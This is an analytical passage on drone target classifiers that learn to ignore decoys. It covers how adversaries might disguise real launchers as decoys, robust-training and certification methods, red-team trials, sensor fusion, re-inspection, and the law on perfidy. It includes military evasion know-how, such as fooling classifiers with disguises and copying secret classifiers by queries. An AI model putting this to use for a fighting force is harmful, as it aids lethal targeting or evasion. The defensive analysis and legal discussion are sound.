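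The main weakness is the number of false flags that analysts must review. If drones pass 2,000 ordinary vehicles a day and the filter for unfamiliar objects flags the usual one in 20, an analyst who spends two minutes on each flag needs more than three hours to clear them. The adversary can cheaply lengthen the queue by leaving odd-looking junk beside the road. Once analysts stop reading the queue, objects labeled "unknown" are in effect discarded.

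### Training against false dismissals

Designers can also make the classifier itself harder to push into a reject class. The standard method is adversarial training, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, writes as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

For each image x with correct label y, the inner part finds the change δ in a permitted set Δ that does the most damage, as measured by the loss ℓ. The outer part then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that damage. In this form, the method gives equal weight to stopping a T-72 from passing as a T-62 and stopping it from passing as a decoy.

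Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, objected that only some errors are useful to an attacker. They introduced a table of costs, C, in which the entry C_jr gives the harm done when an attacker makes an object of class j look like class r. To guard a reject class, a designer would set C_jr to 1 when j is a target and r a reject label, and to 0 everywhere else. In the notation used here, their training then minimises

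$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{j \in T} \frac{1}{N_j} \sum_{i:\, y_i = j} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{r \in R} C_{jr}\, e^{-J_\epsilon(x_i;\, j,\, r)}\Big)$$

The first part is the ordinary loss on N unaltered images. The second part, weighted by α, covers only the real targets, with N_j images of each type j. J is the guaranteed minimum gap between the scores for the correct label j and the reject label r under any change within the attacker's limit ε. If J is positive, no permitted change can lift the reject label above the correct one. With one reject label, a launcher with a guaranteed gap of 3 adds 0.05 to the second part before weighting, while one with a gap of −1 adds 1.31, so training concentrates on launchers that an attacker might get the classifier to reject.

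The loss is slightly stricter than necessary for a target classifier. It penalises the classifier when a T-72's "decoy" score could overtake its "T-72" score, even if the "T-62" score would still be higher than both and the drone would still attack.

Zhang and Evans had no military data and tested their method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The table compares their method with robust training that treats all errors alike. For each, it gives the share of images for which they could not rule out the error they wanted to prevent.

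| Error to prevent | Not ruled out, all errors alike | Not ruled out, chosen errors only | Ordinary errors, all alike | Ordinary errors, chosen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any other digit read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.39% | 3.29% |
| Any other digit read as 8 | 5.24% | 0.54% | 3.39% | 3.52% |
| Any other photograph labelled "ship" | 9.42% | 3.06% | 31.80% | 24.80% |
| Any vehicle labelled as any animal | 12.07% | 8.00% | 31.80% | 27.60% |

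The last row is the closest match to a target classifier, because it covers four kinds of vehicle and six labels an attacker might want those vehicles to receive. It also shows the smallest improvement. The method generally helped more when the list of errors to prevent was short, so designers have a reason not to add reject labels freely.

Focusing on a few errors did little harm in these tests, and on CIFAR-10 it improved ordinary accuracy compared with general robust training. But the network was still a poor classifier. It mislabelled a quarter of ordinary photographs, while the ordinary network in the dustbin experiment mislabelled fewer than 10%. The attacker could also change each colour value by only 2 steps out of 255, a quarter of the usual limit. Zhang and Evans said their technique worked only for toy models and simple attacks.

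### Later work on the same idea

A more practical method came from Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, which they presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. Their classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, labels each copy and takes a vote. If the winning label gets a share p_A of the votes, and the most popular of the harmful labels gets p_B, the object is safe from every harmful label as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

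$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big]$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the votes into a position on the bell curve. Older versions of the method took p_B from the runner-up, whichever label that was.

In an invented example, a T-72 gets 60% of the votes for "T-72", 35% for "T-62" and 5% for "decoy", and σ is 0.5. If "T-62" counts as a harmful error, the safe distance is 0.16. If only "decoy" counts as harmful, the distance is 0.47. Also merging the two tank labels before the vote gives 95% against 5% and raises the distance to 0.82. The network is the same in all three cases, so part of the improvement comes from measuring only the harmful error.

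Training against the specific errors a designer wants to prevent also helps. When Xin and colleagues protected one CIFAR-10 class from one wrong label, they could guarantee protection for 92.4% of the images, compared with 58.0% for the best general method. When they protected several classes from every wrong label, the share fell to 46.8%, compared with 30.2% for the best general method. Zhang and Evans's method guaranteed protection for about the same share in the one-class case (93.5%), but its accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 80.9% for Xin and colleagues' method.

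The vote adds computation, because the drone's computer has to classify many copies of each input. Training is less of an obstacle, at least for small images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports training times of about an hour for the simplest digit task and about a day for TinyImageNet, using part of a data-centre processor.

More seriously, these guarantees cover only small changes to an image, but a rubber-like cover changes most of the pixels that show the launcher. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and a disguised launcher illustrates why. Ideally, the permitted changes Δ would be the disguises that a real crew could fit. Nobody can describe that set in an equation, but designers can sample it by photographing launchers under many covers and training on the pictures. They would lose the guarantee but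 would be training against realistic disguises.

Training only against false dismissals may also make false engagements easier to cause. The second part of the loss does not cover decoys that look like launchers. ATOM's designers trained it against attacks in one direction, and it had almost no defence against attacks in the other. A designer who also penalizes false engagements reduces this risk, but then has more kinds of error to prevent.

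### Testing with real vehicles in disguise

Training photographs cannot show how well a classifier will handle a disguise that nobody has photographed. To find out, an army needs a team that tries to make the classifier dismiss real vehicles, much as the eight Marines tried to evade detection on foot. The team should have time to experiment and samples of the decoys the classifier has learned to ignore. If possible, the vehicles it disguises should include captured enemy launchers, since a cover may work better on one vehicle than another.

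The most useful result is the false-dismissal rate under attack. For N vehicles and a set D of disguises, the worst case is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{d \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the system dismisses vehicle } i \text{ in disguise } d\big]$$

The worst-case rate, which counts a vehicle if any of the disguises gets it dismissed, can be much higher than the average. If each of five disguises gets a different 10% of the vehicles dismissed, the average is 10% and the worst case is 50%. An enemy who has captured a drone and can test every disguise against it will get close to the worst case, while one who has to guess will get something nearer the average.

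A report that gives only accuracy could conceal a classifier that dismisses almost every real launcher. Xin and colleagues also tested their method on photographs of skin lesions, where they treated calling a malignant lesion benign as ten times worse than the reverse error. All eight methods they compared were between 80% and 84% accurate, but the share of malignant lesions they recognised ranged from 0.8% to 41.3%, even without an attack. Most lesions in the collection were benign, so a classifier could score well by nearly always answering "benign". Real launchers are similarly rare among decoys and farm vehicles.

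Chen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of error rates instead of a single figure. At each point, rejecting an image counts as an error if the image was altered by no more than a set amount. That limit rises along the curve from zero, where only rejections of unaltered images count as errors, to the maximum, where every rejection does. Readers can then apply the penalties that suit their own use.

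A field trial could measure a disguise by how much work it takes the crew instead of by the size of the alteration. Testers might report false dismissals for a launcher that is bare, under a net, under a rubber-like cover, and under the same cover with a cold engine. They should also record how long each launcher takes to get ready to fire. If only the cold-engine version works, and it delays the first shot by an hour, the disguise is much less attractive to the enemy.

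Such trials are slow and tie up scarce vehicles, and small ones provide little evidence. If a classifier recognises a disguised launcher on all of 30 independent passes, the actual false-dismissal rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. With 60 out of 60, the upper limit falls to 4.9%. Passes over the same vehicle on the same afternoon are hardly independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. The trials also cover only the disguises the team thinks of.

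### Requiring two sensors to agree

A stricter rule for dismissal is that two sensors must both identify the object as a decoy. Suppose a disguise fools a camera with probability 0.6 and a radar with probability 0.3. If the sensors err independently, it fools both with probability

$$0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$$

If the army dismisses an object only when both the camera and the radar recognise it as a decoy, it will dismiss fewer decoys. For example, if the camera recognises 90% of decoys and the radar 80%, and their errors are independent, both will recognise only 72%.

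The earlier example of 10 launchers and 90 decoys shows when this is worthwhile. This time, we assume that the adversary has disguised all 10 launchers and that every missile hits.

| Rule for dismissal | Launchers left | Decoys left | Destroyed with 20 missiles | Destroyed with 40 missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoy class | 10 | 90 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Camera alone | 4 | 9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Radar alone | 7 | 18 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
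| Both must agree | 8.2 | 25.2 | 4.9 | 8.2 |

Requiring agreement is the best rule with 40 missiles, but with only 20 the army does better to trust the radar alone, because the stricter rule lets through more decoys, which use up missiles it can't spare. An army short of missiles could instead take another look at the objects on which the sensors disagree.

The figure of 18% depends heavily on independence. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the probability that a disguise passes both sensors is

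$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are its chances against each sensor. A correlation of 0.3 raises the result from 18% to about 25%. At worst, every disguise that fools the radar also fools the camera, and the result is 30%. The camera then adds no protection against disguised launchers. If the sensors' successes on decoys overlap in the same way, the rule dismisses 80% of decoys and is no different from using the radar alone.

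Two cameras that look through the same haze, or two networks trained on the same photographs of decoys, tend to fail together. A radar and an infrared camera should be more independent, since a cover that hides heat doesn't necessarily weaken a radar echo, and some covers might even help one sensor while fooling the other. But the adversary will look for a disguise that defeats both. Designers should therefore measure how often a disguise fools both sensors at once, rather than multiply the results of separate tests.

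### Remembering and rechecking dismissed objects

An inflatable launcher doesn't move under its own power or fire missiles, so if a drone has recorded an object doing either, the army has a strong reason to override any later "decoy" label. To use this evidence, the system has to keep a record of each object after dismissing it and match objects between flights.

The record should be used only to cancel a dismissal, when it shows that the object has moved. An army that dismisses an object because it has stayed still for a long time could repeat the Axis mistake at Munassib.

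Gaps in coverage are the main weakness. If drones watch an area 20% of the time and a launcher makes five short moves at random moments, the drones have a 33% chance of missing all five. A crew that listens for drones and moves between flights will escape notice more often. The adversary can also tow its inflatable decoys around so that the army sees them move and wastes missiles on them.

Random re-inspection needs less coverage because the army takes a closer look at only some of its dismissed objects each day. If it picks 10% of them at random and a closer look exposes a disguised launcher 70% of the time, a launcher that stays in place has a 7% chance of being discovered each day, 52% over ten days and 89% over thirty. If there are 100 dismissed objects and each closer look costs $2,000, ten days of checks cost $200,000, a tenth of the value of one launcher.

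The same checks help the army judge whether the share of real launchers has passed the break-even point, and the army can retrain the classifier on the launchers they expose.

The calculation assumes that each look has an independent chance of seeing through the disguise. But a cover that fools the closer look once will probably fool it again the next day, so thirty days of checks with the same camera may achieve little more than one. Re-inspection is also slow, while a launcher needs only minutes to come out and fire. Re-inspection therefore suits a quiet front, where launchers sit in place for weeks, better than a fast-moving battle.

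### Secrecy and changing the list

An adversary who doesn't know which objects the classifier ignores has to guess what to imitate. Keeping the list of those objects secret takes little effort, and it may work better for an army than for a company that sells access to its model. Miller and colleagues describe attackers who copied undisclosed classifiers by sending them queries, perhaps ten thousand or more, and add that large networks may require many times that number. A launcher crew gets only one trial per drone flight. At ten flights a day, ten thousand trials would take nearly three years, and the crew would seldom know the result.

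A crew disguising its equipment doesn't need to copy the whole classifier if it can guess that the enemy has learned to recognise its side's decoys, and a captured drone may remove the need to guess. Miller and colleagues note earlier findings that altered images which fool one network often fool others with a different design and different training data, which makes an army's tests on its own software more useful. Secrecy also harms the side that relies on it, because outside experts can't test a list they aren't allowed to see, and operators who don't know what their system ignores are less likely to notice when it goes wrong.

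Changing the list of reject labels from time to time makes an adversary's knowledge of it less useful. If the army removes "inflatable M270" from the list for a month, launchers disguised as inflatables lose their protection, but the army goes back to wasting missiles on real inflatables. An adversary who can't predict when the class is active faces much the same risk as if the army struck decoys at random. In the earlier game, the army had to strike seven out of eight decoy-looking objects to deter the disguise, so it would have to switch the class off seven eighths of the time. The army also has to test each new version against disguised vehicles, or it will be relying on a classifier whose weaknesses it hasn't measured.

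Designers can also randomise the classifier's inner workings. Miller and colleagues discuss a defence that blanks out a random part of each input, so that an attacker can't be sure which features the classifier will use. On CIFAR-10, even in the best case, the classifier still mislabelled a quarter of the attacked images, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell significantly.

### What the law permits

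International law treats imitating a decoy very differently from imitating a civilian vehicle. The main text, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses of war in Article 37. These are acts that mislead an enemy without abusing the enemy's respect for legal protection or breaking any other rule. The treaty's examples include camouflage and decoys. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives a similar list that includes paint, nets and smoke.

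Neither list mentions a real launcher disguised as a decoy, but the reasoning seems to cover it. CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a legal reference page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, cites the Red Cross commentary on customary law, which says that perfidy requires the enemy's confidence to rest on a situation that calls for protection under humanitarian law. No rule obliges an army to spare an inflatable tank, and a drone crew that ignores one does so to save a missile. A launcher that looks inflatable therefore doesn't exploit the crew's respect for the law. The same applies to the British tanks at El Alamein, which were disguised as army trucks that the enemy was free to attack.

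Disguising a launcher as a civilian delivery van could be perfidy if the crew uses the disguise to get into position and then fires from it. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, and lists feigning civilian status as an example. Article 44 separately requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they attack or prepare to attack. Painting a red cross on the van would be unlawful even if nobody fired, because Article 38 bans any improper use of the emblem.

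The boundary is less clear for a crew that uses a civilian disguise only to survive, because hiding from a drone doesn't in itself kill, injure or capture anyone. CCDCOE quotes the US military's law of war manual, which suggests that feigning protection to capture enemy personnel may not be prohibited, although Article 37 explicitly mentions capture. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that the present law fails in its purpose of preventing malicious use of the protections it offers. Designers can't assume that an enemy will avoid civilian disguises, or that every civilian disguise is a war crime.

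The law also limits how an army may respond. Random strikes on rejected objects would discourage disguises, but Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage. An army in doubt about whether a normally civilian object is serving the military must presume that it is not. Article 50 applies a similar presumption to people, so an army in doubt about a driver must treat the driver as a civilian. Suspecting that one delivery van in thirty hides a launcher would not justify firing at vans at random.

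Apparent decoys of military equipment are probably easier to justify as targets, since a dummy launcher in a field serves a military purpose and has no civilian use. Even then, Article 51 forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attacking an object with only a 3% chance of being a launcher offers little expected advantage, so a family living next door could be reason enough not to fire.

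Designers have a legal reason to give decoys and civilian objects separate reject labels. If a classifier puts inflatable launchers and civilian lorries under one label, "not a target", the army is allowed to send drones to inspect a random sample of those objects, but not to shoot at any of them.
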